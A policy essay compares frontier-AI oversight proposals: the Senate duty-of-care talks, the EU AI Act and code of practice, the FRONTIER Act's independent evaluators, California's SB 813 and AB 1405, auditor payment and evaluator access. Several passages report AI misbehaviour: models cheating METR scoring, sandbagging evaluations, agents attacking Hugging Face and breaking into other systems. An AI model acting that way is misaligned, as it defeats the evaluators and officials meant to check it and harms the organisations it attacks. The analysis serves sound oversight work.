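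Officials may block model releases without waiting for a statute. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed in its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, American developers already face prior review, in the form that is hardest to comply with because the criteria are unspecified.

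### A duty of care

The duty of care that Senate negotiators considered in September 2026 is more general. An early version would have made preventing catastrophic risks an aim of product design, according to a Senate aide in Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A few days later the negotiators were discussing the version based on reasonable steps. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those steps and sent government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

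A company could meet a duty to aim at preventing catastrophe with sincere but poor work, because that duty concerns its purpose. If the law instead requires the company to take reasonable steps, good intentions are no defence, because the duty concerns what the company does.

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who used it in 1947 in a case about a drifting barge. A person must take a precaution if

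*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss it guards against, and *P* is the probability of that loss. For a precaution that only partly works, *P* is the reduction in probability that it achieves.

Suppose that waiting a month for the filter would cost the company $200 million, and that an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage. The company then has to wait if the filter would lower the probability of a pandemic by more than 1 in 5,000. The evaluator thinks the reduction is 1 in 1,000, which makes waiting worth $1 billion. The company's staff think it is 1 in 100,000, which makes waiting worth $10 million. Both sides accept the formula and disagree only about *P*, which nobody has the data to measure to within a factor of 100.

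So the developer can't be sure in advance that it complies, though it can collect evidence that it tried. The power to request proof would help the government because the company would have to explain its reasoning before anything went wrong. But a company can write a long document about its careful process for nearly any decision, so officials would need enough expertise to recognize bad reasoning.

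Companies might also defend themselves by citing each other's conduct. If none of the five leading developers waits for filters, waiting looks like more than reasonable care requires. Hand rejected this argument in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be negligent. He held a tugboat owner responsible for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs had none. A court would probably find it harder to reach that conclusion about AI than about radios, which were cheap and plainly worked.

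In exchange for the duty, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators also disagreed about how far to go. When the talks stalled at the end of the month, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether the senators would manage to introduce a bill before the election. President Trump had said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. This is a fair point about fraud or hacking, which are already illegal, but existing law mostly deals with harm after it happens.

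### The EU's duties

The EU's AI Act imposes something close to a duty of care, though its Article 53 is mainly about information. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A regulator can check compliance with most of these requirements by asking for the documents.

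Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods (including adversarial testing), "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't say how far a provider has to mitigate a risk, so on its own it would do about as much to resolve the pathogen dispute as the duty of care does.

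A code of practice fills much of this gap. Independent experts wrote it in 2025 with contributions from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission approved it. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the code to show compliance with Article 55, while one that doesn't, such as Meta, has to show compliance by other adequate means. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

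This is the closest equivalent to an unreasonable-risk clause now in operation, though it is part of a voluntary code. It also has the weakness of the developer-written framework, because signatories set much of the test for "acceptable" themselves. A signatory can tell whether it has followed the code's procedures but can't be certain that the Commission will accept its judgement of the risk.

### Banning capabilities

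Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include accelerating AI research, accessing secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down.

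The scope of the ban depends on whether a model must have all of these abilities or only one. Frontier models already write their developers' internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as AP reported in December. If one ability is enough, the bill may already ban models that people use every day. If all are required, a developer could release a model that speeds up AI research and breaks into networks but reliably shuts down when told to. Developers can't know before training a model what it will be able to do, so a ban on release is much easier to obey than a ban on development. The obvious way to evade either ban is to test the model badly or train it to do badly on the tests.

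Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs more capable AI, until safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut their systems down. A drill could easily test this capability. But developers who publish a model's weights can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so the bill would have to forbid such releases or exempt them.

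### Who should write the safety requirement

Apart from the outright bans, these proposals mostly depend on a written standard for how safe a model must be. In California the developer writes the standard, while the coalition behind ARI's September letter wants the government to write it. Twenty organisations signed the letter, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as did Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

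The first argument for the developers is that they know the most. They built the models, run the most tests, and see failures months before anyone else. ARI concedes in its August blueprint that developers have the deepest technical expertise. Developers are also faster. If researchers find a new way around safeguards in March, a company can add a new test to its framework by April. A federal agency has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, answer them and issue a final version, which would probably take until at least the following winter. And if five companies each write their own framework, one of them may find a method that no agency would have thought of.

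Knowing how to make a model safe doesn't settle how much safety the public is owed, though. A company that waits a month for a filter bears the cost of the delay, while most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people. ARI argues that developers should contribute to the standard but not write it. A company that can tighten its framework in a day can also loosen it just as quickly.

The letter relies mostly on distrust. It accuses the companies of releasing products that endangered users and of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. These accusations are a reason to have someone else check the companies' work, but they don't show that officials would write better safety requirements. Competition is a better argument for minimum requirements. A company with a strict threshold loses a month of sales each time it applies that threshold,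 while its rivals keep selling. If a minimum binds all of them, a company that would have been cautious anyway loses fewer sales by being cautious.

ARI's blueprint shows how government-set minimums might work. Every framework would address five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. For each, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk, why the tests are sufficient, when it would notify the government, and at what threshold it must act. The thresholds would have to be "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", so a developer could not merely promise to consider the evidence. The regulator would update the minimums periodically, using the companies' published commitments, independent research, and analysis from CAISI, the Commerce Department's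 testing body.

The developer would still write its own framework, but it could no longer choose a threshold below the minimum. To prove a breach, the government would compare the framework with a published standard, and the developer could make the same comparison beforehand. This is a large advantage over a duty of care if the standard is specific and roughly right.

It is difficult to choose a test that is even roughly right. If a regulator chooses a bad one, everybody has to spend money on it, and companies may treat passing it as sufficient. ARI would let the technical requirements relax as safety science improves, but the safety margin could never fall below that of the previous cycle. This would stop companies, and perhaps an administration friendly to them, from undoing the rules, but somebody would have to compare margins across different tests. If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks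 on the first test, and a better test shows that the true figure was always 80%, it isn't clear whether a new minimum of 85% is higher or lower than the old one.

ARI's proposal also creates a problem with incentives, because it would let a developer that demonstrates stronger safeguards prompt higher minimums for everyone. A company that has already paid for such a safeguard may be glad to see its rivals forced to buy one. But a company still experimenting with one has a reason to keep quiet, since its experiment could become compulsory.

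ARI's strictest rule is that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should halt until they resolve the dispute. This would stop the release of the pathogen model, which seems the right default in that case because a month's delay would do far less harm than a pandemic. As a general rule, though, it gives great power to whoever can start a dispute, so the law would need to define who may raise one, the minimum evidence required, and the deadline for deciding it.

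### The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements

The FRONTIER Act falls between California's approach and ARI's. Large developers would write their own frameworks, but only after the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were due, with about six months to adapt. The bill lacks ARI's rule against lowering the minimums, and the Under Secretary could weaken them at any yearly review.

The extent of this power depends on what counts as a minimum requirement. The regulations must "address each of the requirements of section 4(a)", which requires information about thresholds, testing, security and so on. A cautious Under Secretary could read this as a power over disclosure and require, for example, that developers state their thresholds in numbers. The company in the example could then release its model as long as it had clearly described its lax policy. A bolder Under Secretary could read it as a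 power over the content of developers' policies and forbid them to set their threshold for pathogen assistance above a certain level, which would make the company's policy unlawful.

The words "at a minimum" before the list of subjects support the bolder reading, as does the ordinary meaning of a minimum requirement. But section 4(a) is mostly about describing what the developer does, and a company with billions at stake would argue that Congress does not delegate the power to set safety levels in a clause about a document's contents. An administration that prefers self-policing could also comply by repeating the list in slightly different words.

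The second gap is in section 4(a), which requires developers to comply with a framework that satisfies "the following requirements", then lists them without mentioning the Under Secretary's regulations. The section's penalties are for violations of "this section". A court would probably treat the regulations as filling in the list, since they would otherwise have little purpose, but a developer with a weak framework could contest this for a year or two while its model stayed on sale. Congress could close both gaps by adding to section 4(a) that a framework must also satisfy the regulations, and to section 3 that the regulations may themselves set the thresholds and safeguards.

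## Where evaluators may use their judgement

Even with good minimum requirements, somebody has to examine what each company does. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for two kinds of examination. A yearly compliance audit of large developers checks only whether each developer follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy assessment of very large developers, an IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so a developer can pass one examination and fail the other.

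Suppose the company with the pathogen model ran a trial before release. Twenty amateurs worked through a harmless planning exercise with the model's help, and another 20 had only the internet. Six of those with the model got the plan right, compared with one of those without it. The company's framework requires such a trial for each new model, a vice-president's signature on the results, and a halt if more than half of the assisted amateurs succeed. The company followed its framework, because it ran the trial, the vice-president signed the results, and the 30% success rate was below the threshold for a halt.

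An auditor can confirm all of this from the records in a few days and report that the company has complied. The IVO reads the same records and, without contradicting the auditor, finds a serious deficiency, because the model raised the success rate from 5% to 30% and the framework lets the company release it anyway.

Auditors need some judgement too. If two volunteers had dropped out and the company had gone ahead with 18, the auditor would have to decide whether this was a "material" deviation from the framework. But a second auditor would usually agree, because both would compare the same conduct with the same text. The bill therefore requires less of auditors. They need demonstrated competence and experience of working with technical experts, but not a government licence. Illinois' yearly audits are also compliance audits, so this company would pass there too.

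### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO's task is to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The most natural way to apply the definition is to compare expected values. Let *B* be the expected benefit over a year, and let each possible catastrophe have an annual probability *p*, with the safeguards in place, and do damage *L*. The model passes if

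*B* > *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

with one term for each catastrophe. An IVO could avoid writing down any numbers, but it would still have to make roughly this comparison.

The trial supplies only part of one *p*. To get from 6 successes in 20 to the probability of a man-made outbreak, the IVO has to estimate how many people would seriously try in a year, what share of them would get past the safeguards, and how often such a person would succeed from start to finish. One careful evaluator might estimate that 20 people would try, 10% would get past the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 of those would succeed, which makes the annual probability 1 in 500. Another might estimate 5 people, 5% and 1 in 5,000, which makes it 1 in 20,000. Their estimates differ by factors of only 4, 2 and 5, but the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of 40.

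They could also read the trial itself differently. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in its favour a little under 5% of the time. One evaluator may reasonably consider this result a clear warning, while the other may reasonably want a trial with 200 people before drawing any conclusion.

Calculating *L* requires a dollar value for a human life, which the bill doesn't set. At $10 million a life, an outbreak that killed 200,000 people would cost $2 trillion. The first evaluator would then estimate an expected loss of $4 billion a year, and the second would estimate $100 million a year.

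The benefits may be even harder to estimate than the risks. Suppose customers gain $40 billion a year from using the model, but would gain $38 billion from the company's previous model if this one didn't exist. The new model's benefit is $40 billion if the evaluator compares it with nothing, or $2 billion if the evaluator compares it with the best alternative. The bill doesn't specify which comparison to use. The model passes on both evaluators' estimates of risk if the benefit is $40 billion, but only on the second evaluator's if it is $2 billion. An economist would usually choose the smaller figure, since the decision is whether people should have this model in addition to what they already have.

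An IVO is probably not the right body to make this choice. The bill would require licence applicants to describe their staff's technical qualifications, and the most likely applicants are organisations that test models. People who are good at getting past a model's safeguards have no special knowledge of what the model is worth to hospitals and accountants. The developer knows more about that, but it has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Even a perfect estimate of the total benefit would not settle whether a gain to customers can justify a risk to people who never agreed to bear it, which is a political question.

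Even if everybody agreed on the numbers, the test would still allow a more useful model to pose more danger, because it compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. With benefits of $40 billion and a possible loss of $2 trillion, a model passes until the annual probability of disaster reaches 2%. Suppose that probability is 1 in 500, and the filter would halve it at a cost of $200 million in delayed sales. The filter would cut the expected loss from $4 billion to $2 billion, so Learned Hand's formula for reasonable care would require the company to wait for it. The bill's test would not, because the $40 billion in benefits already exceeds the expected loss without the filter. The IVO's report must recommend the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, and on these figures none is necessary.

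Congress could fix this by adding that mitigation is acceptable only if the developer has also taken every precaution that costs less than the risk it removes. Otherwise, the bill's test could be weaker than ordinary negligence law for the best-selling models.

### The EU's acceptance criteria

The EU's code of practice leaves a model's benefits out of the decision about whether its risks are acceptable. A company that signs the code must define tiers for each of the four risks it always has to assess. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to make the decision, and leaves a safety margin for test errors and safeguards that may fail.

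A signatory might decide, for example, not to release a model that raises amateurs' success rate in a standard trial by 15 percentage points, and might stop at 10 points to leave a margin. The pathogen model, which raises it by 25 points, would clearly fail. Two evaluators could agree on that even if they disagreed about how many people want to start a pandemic or how useful a chatbot is to accountants.

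The only difficult judgement is the choice of 15 points, which the company makes itself, though the European Commission can challenge it. So the code gives a usable test to a company with a stake in the result, while the FRONTIER Act gives an independent evaluator a test that is very hard to apply. It should be possible to combine the usable test with the independent evaluator. The Under Secretary of Commerce could set tiers by regulation, after hearing from economists and the public about benefits, and IVOs could then measure models against those tiers.

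### Why a number doesn't settle the matter

Evaluators would probably still have to use judgement however precisely the tiers were written. For example, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

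A model cheats in such a test when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting cheated runs as failures gives the lowest estimate of the model's horizon, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. The same recorded attempts would put GPT-5.6 Sol well below the limit or far above it, depending on how evaluators counted the cheated runs.

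No scoring method is right for every purpose. A manager who wants to know how much work the model will finish should count cheating as failure. But skilful cheating is evidence of danger to somebody worried that the model will get around its controls, and a score that treats it like an ordinary wrong answer hides that evidence. A cheated run also doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

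Even if the legislature fixed the scoring method, evaluators would still have to decide whether each odd shortcut was cheating or an efficient solution that the test's designers hadn't thought of, and the next model would find shortcuts that the regulations didn't describe. METR didn't consider its own June estimates robust. A sensible statute would require evaluators to report the result under each plausible scoring method and explain which one they relied on, so that officials can see how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

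### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to the IVO

The bill gives IVOs wide discretion and surrounds it with controls, most of them in the hands of the Under Secretary.

| Matter | What the IVO decides | What limits its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Which benchmarks, metrics and techniques to use | The Under Secretary must approve the IVO's plan and set minimum requirements for assessments |
| Frequency | How often to report, in its "professional judgment" | At least one report every six months; the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time |
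| Severity | Whether a weakness is a deficiency, and whether it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The benefit-risk test; a signed certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material |
| Sufficiency of a fix | Whether the developer's response is adequate | Loss of the licence if models it verified turn out to fall short |

The person who signs the report must also certify that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the regulations. An IVO can subcontract specialised work, such as biology trials, but it stays responsible for the whole assessment. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

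To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an evaluator can discover that a safeguard is weak but can't make the developer build a better one. An Under Secretary who wanted the system to work would presumably require only a plan adequate to detect weak safeguards, but one who didn't could use the literal reading to refuse every application.

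The duty to retain an IVO starts only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary refused to license any, the duty would never start. If the Under Secretary licensed a single small IVO with room for one client, that would start the one-year period for every very large developer, and all but one of them might have nobody to hire when it ended. Congress could prevent both problems by setting a fixed start date and having the government do the assessments when no IVO is available.

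The grounds for losing the licence include misleading statements in the plan, failure to follow it, a loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. The most important ground is that models the IVO verified have failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful, but it may also make their reports less useful. An IVO can protect itself by listing 60 possible deficiencies with a recommendation for each, which may make the two that matter hard to find. The Under Secretary also decides after the event what counts as acceptable, so an IVO may pay as much attention to the Under Secretary's views as to its own tests.

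Apart from losing its licence, an IVO faces few penalties. The bill forbids it to lie in a report, but the civil fines in the section on IVOs apply only to developers. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If the IVO complied with its obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance, its conduct can't count as wilful misconduct. Because the exception covers only death and injury, a bank that lost $3 billion in a cyberattack could not sue an IVO that had deliberately ignored the weakness that allowed it.

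The case for immunity is that evaluators are small compared with the possible losses. An organisation with $30 million in revenue could not insure itself against a $2 trillion claim, and would probably decline the work. ARI accepts some early protection where government examiners check the same things, but objects to immunity once the public relies mainly on IVOs. It argues that nothing could be worse for frontier safety than a thriving market of evaluators who are not liable for their own negligence.

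Both sides have a point, and a cap on damages would address most of their concerns. If a negligent IVO's liability were capped at ten times the annual fee its client pays, it could buy insurance but would still have a lot to lose. Its insurer would also have a reason to check its work.

### California's auditors and the levels of assurance

California's SB 813 also uses the term IVO, but it gives IVOs far less power than the federal bill does. Governor Newsom signed it and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating organisations with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No developer has to hire one. The office of Jerry McNerney, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 813, describes the law as a "voluntary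 flexible framework" (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office).

AB 1405 is compulsory, but only for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must register with the agency before they sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not assess their own work, or assign anyone who held a responsible job at the company, in the area under audit, during the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe what they could not assess and any gaps in the evidence, which should help readers judge how much a clean result is worth.

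Restrictions on moving in the other direction, from auditor to company, are weaker. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start negotiating with the company as soon as the audit ends.

An early version of SB 813 had a more controversial provision, since removed, that would have given a developer with a certified model a rebuttable presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An injured person would have had to overcome that presumption to win, so a certificate, and an evaluator willing to grant it, would have been very valuable to a developer. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Companies therefore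 have less reason to volunteer for one, but they also have less to gain from a lenient evaluator.

Newsom has since used an executive order to move some deadlines in both laws forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators to work inside frontier companies and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

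The California laws regulate who may call themselves an auditor, but a qualified auditor can still do a shallow audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At the first level, which is the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at the whole organisation. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, but at the fourth the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the companies closest to the state of the art.

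The level of assurance matters much more when an evaluator finds no problem than when it finds one. If an evaluator with limited access gets the pathogen model to give dangerous help, that shows the model can do so, whatever the evaluator didn't see. If the same evaluator finds nothing, the model may still be dangerous, because the company may have supplied a version with unusually strict filters or the evaluator may have lacked the time to get past them. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe the limits of its work. It could usefully add a minimum level of assurance for any finding that a developer's safeguards are acceptable.

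Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a report misleading within days. Under a similar provision in the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to issue a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, though this still depends on the IVO noticing the change.

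### Payment by the assessed company

The FRONTIER Act would have the developer choose its own IVO. The section on IVOs doesn't mention fees, but the developer "retains" the IVO, so it would presumably pay it too. For the compliance audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the results and forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs contains neither prohibition, although the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on conflicts of interest and could include both. SB 813 allows California's IVOs to accept market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the outcome.

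These clauses prevent the crudest bribes, but evaluators still face ordinary commercial pressure. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. An adverse finding may cost it $25 million in future fees, even if the developer pays this year's fee in full. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her that they watch their words so that developers will keep granting them access (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

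An evaluator can also depend on a developer without receiving a fee. METR investigated an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, reported that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings, but an evaluator without the credits might have had to do a much smaller investigation.

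The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there that divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

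Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

This is unusually good evidence, because the random assignment rules out the possibility that honest auditors happened to work for cleaner plants. But the experimenters changed several things together, so the result doesn't show how much a central pool would achieve without repeat measurements. Also, a second engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument measures the annual probability of a pandemic, so the government couldn't pay an IVO a bonus for estimating that probability correctly. It could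 pay for repeat tests of narrower claims, such as whether a filter blocks 95% of attempts to get past it.

The FRONTIER Act has the beginnings of the Gujarat reform, since the Under Secretary could order an additional assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The rest would be easy to add. Siegel-Singh favours a pool of money from companies and governments, which Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. ARI would pass all fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate evaluators, and cap the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap would have to be high, because with five developers, an IVO that works only on frontier AI must get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them. Assigning IVOs to developers would do more than a cap, because developers then couldn't punish an IVO by switching to another.

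### Licensed evaluators or government examiners

If private evaluators' independence is so hard to secure, the government could do the work itself, and ARI's blueprint starts with that approach. Federal teams would test the models, and a standing oversight team would examine each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. Much like the FRONTIER Act, ARI separates checking compliance from judging adequacy, but it differs on who should do each. Private evaluators could eventually take over most of the compliance work, while the government would always judge adequacy, because ARI regards that as a public policy decision.

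The shift would happen in three phases, separately for each kind of risk. At first, only the government examines developers. Once an official certifies that enough private capacity exists, each developer also hires an accredited IVO, which examines the same things as the government. In the last phase, the developer chooses one IVO and the government assigns another, while federal teams still do some of the examinations. A large difference between two results would trigger a review. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but two honest evaluators can differ widely on adequacy, so a gap shouldn't by itself count against either of them.

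Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility to keep standards high. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from mandatory audits, but they acknowledge the weaknesses of private auditing. They want better ways of paying auditors "urgently explored", and a body to oversee auditors like the one that inspects American accounting firms.

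Government examiners are clearly more commercially independent than private ones, because developers cannot switch to a competitor. They may still hope for a job at a developer, so ARI would restrict such moves for public and private examiners alike. But government examiners are less politically independent, because they work for an administration that may be quarrelling with one developer and courting another. A president who prefers that developers police themselves could leave examiners' posts unfilled, whereas an IVO that already had a licence and clients could carry on. The IVO would still face some risk, because the Under Secretary controls its licence, but revoking the licence requires a formal finding, which leaving a post vacant does not.

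On capacity, neither camp's case is as strong as it suggests. ARI admits that the government probably can't examine every developer continuously as the industry grows, though it blames the volume of work rather than a lack of competence. It also points out that no healthy market of IVOs exists today, and Brundage and colleagues agree that the supply of auditors must grow rapidly. If five developers were each examined twice a year for five kinds of risk, that would make 50 examinations a year. A team of six that needs six weeks for each examination can do about eight a year, so the whole programme would need seven teams, or 42 people. That is a small office by federal standards, but all 42 would need skills that the developers also want, and a ministry and a non-profit would face much the same shortage.

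Private bodies can probably pay staff more than the government can for now, unless Congress grants the special hiring and salary powers that ARI asks for. They can also recruit faster and drop a useless test without a rulemaking. These advantages help them measure what a model does, but have little bearing on how much risk the public should accept in return for a better model, which is the part of the FRONTIER Act's test that an IVO is worst placed to decide.

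So it would be more sensible for the government to set the acceptable level of risk, assign the evaluator and collect the fee, and for IVOs to run the tests and report how far a model is from the limit. The evaluator of the pathogen model would then no longer have to estimate the model's value, and would dispute with the company only whether the trial was sound and whether the filter works. Leaving the final decision to officials would also lessen the constitutional doubts about giving public power to private bodies.

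## What evaluators may see and what must be reported

The evaluator needs the pathogen trial's raw records to tell whether the trial was sound, and needs to attack the filter to tell whether it works. The company controls access to both. If it can choose what to hand over, the evaluator will be judging the company's selection. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the strongest independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, survive on "whatever access they can negotiate".

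Some dangers show up only in a company's records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. An outsider testing the public version of those models might never have learned of these incidents.

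The version of the model that the evaluator tests also matters. Suppose the evaluator tries 300 times to get dangerous help past the filter and fails every time. If 1% of such attempts succeed, 300 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time. So the evaluator can't rule out a 1% success rate, which would mean 100 successes a year if determined people made 10,000 attempts a year. The evaluator also wouldn't know how good the help was, because it never saw any. Testing the model with the filter removed would show how good the help is and what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

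### The FRONTIER Act's access clause

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires a very large developer to give its IVO "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The bill requires only "timely" access and doesn't define the term, although a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this as access "at any time".

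The developer may impose reasonable security protocols if they are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Requiring evaluators to work in the company's offices on its computers would probably qualify, but requiring them to submit every test question for approval a week ahead probably wouldn't. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, so officials can at least see that the company withheld something. Compliance auditors have a similar right of access, but a developer can forbid them to take notes or copy documents, and the bill doesn't require those restrictions to be narrowly tailored.

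The clause clearly covers models that only the developer's staff use, because the section applies to catastrophic risks from internal use. It doesn't mention model weights, though an IVO could argue that weights are part of the developer's "systems" or are information the IVO needs. But the bill's preemption section lists model weights, training data and source code among the things that states could no longer make developers show to evaluators. A company's lawyers would argue that Congress would have named weights in this clause too if it had meant to include them. The IVO seems to have the better argument when it can explain why a test needs the weights, but it might have to win that argument in court while the model was on sale.

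The clause also doesn't mention versions with the safeguards removed. The right of access presumably covers such a version if the developer already has one, but it may not oblige the developer to make one. The bill also doesn't specify who pays for the computing, how many queries an evaluator may run, or whether the developer may watch the tests. A developer that records every question can train its model to handle those questions and little else. The Under Secretary could deal with all this in the minimum requirements for assessments, though adding a sentence to the bill would be safer.

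The bill would give government officials no right to test a model themselves. The Under Secretary could read the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials, but would depend on the IVO's findings.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's required documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a provider that refuses access faces a fine.

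Article 92 mentions source code and APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model, but not weights. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, the Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. If employees can use an unfiltered version, the Commission can ask for it too.

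The regulation also covers the practical points that the FRONTIER Act omits. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how much traffic it must handle, and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the tests. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

However, these powers may not extend to a model before its release. Hardwareluxx explained that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and that experts therefore doubted whether it covered the summer's incidents. A Commission official said the Act can apply when a model escapes a test environment and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Commission might therefore have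 to wait until the pathogen model was released, while an American IVO could examine it as soon as the developer's staff started using it. A good statute would combine the IVO's early access with the Commission's detailed list.

### How the Commission has used its powers

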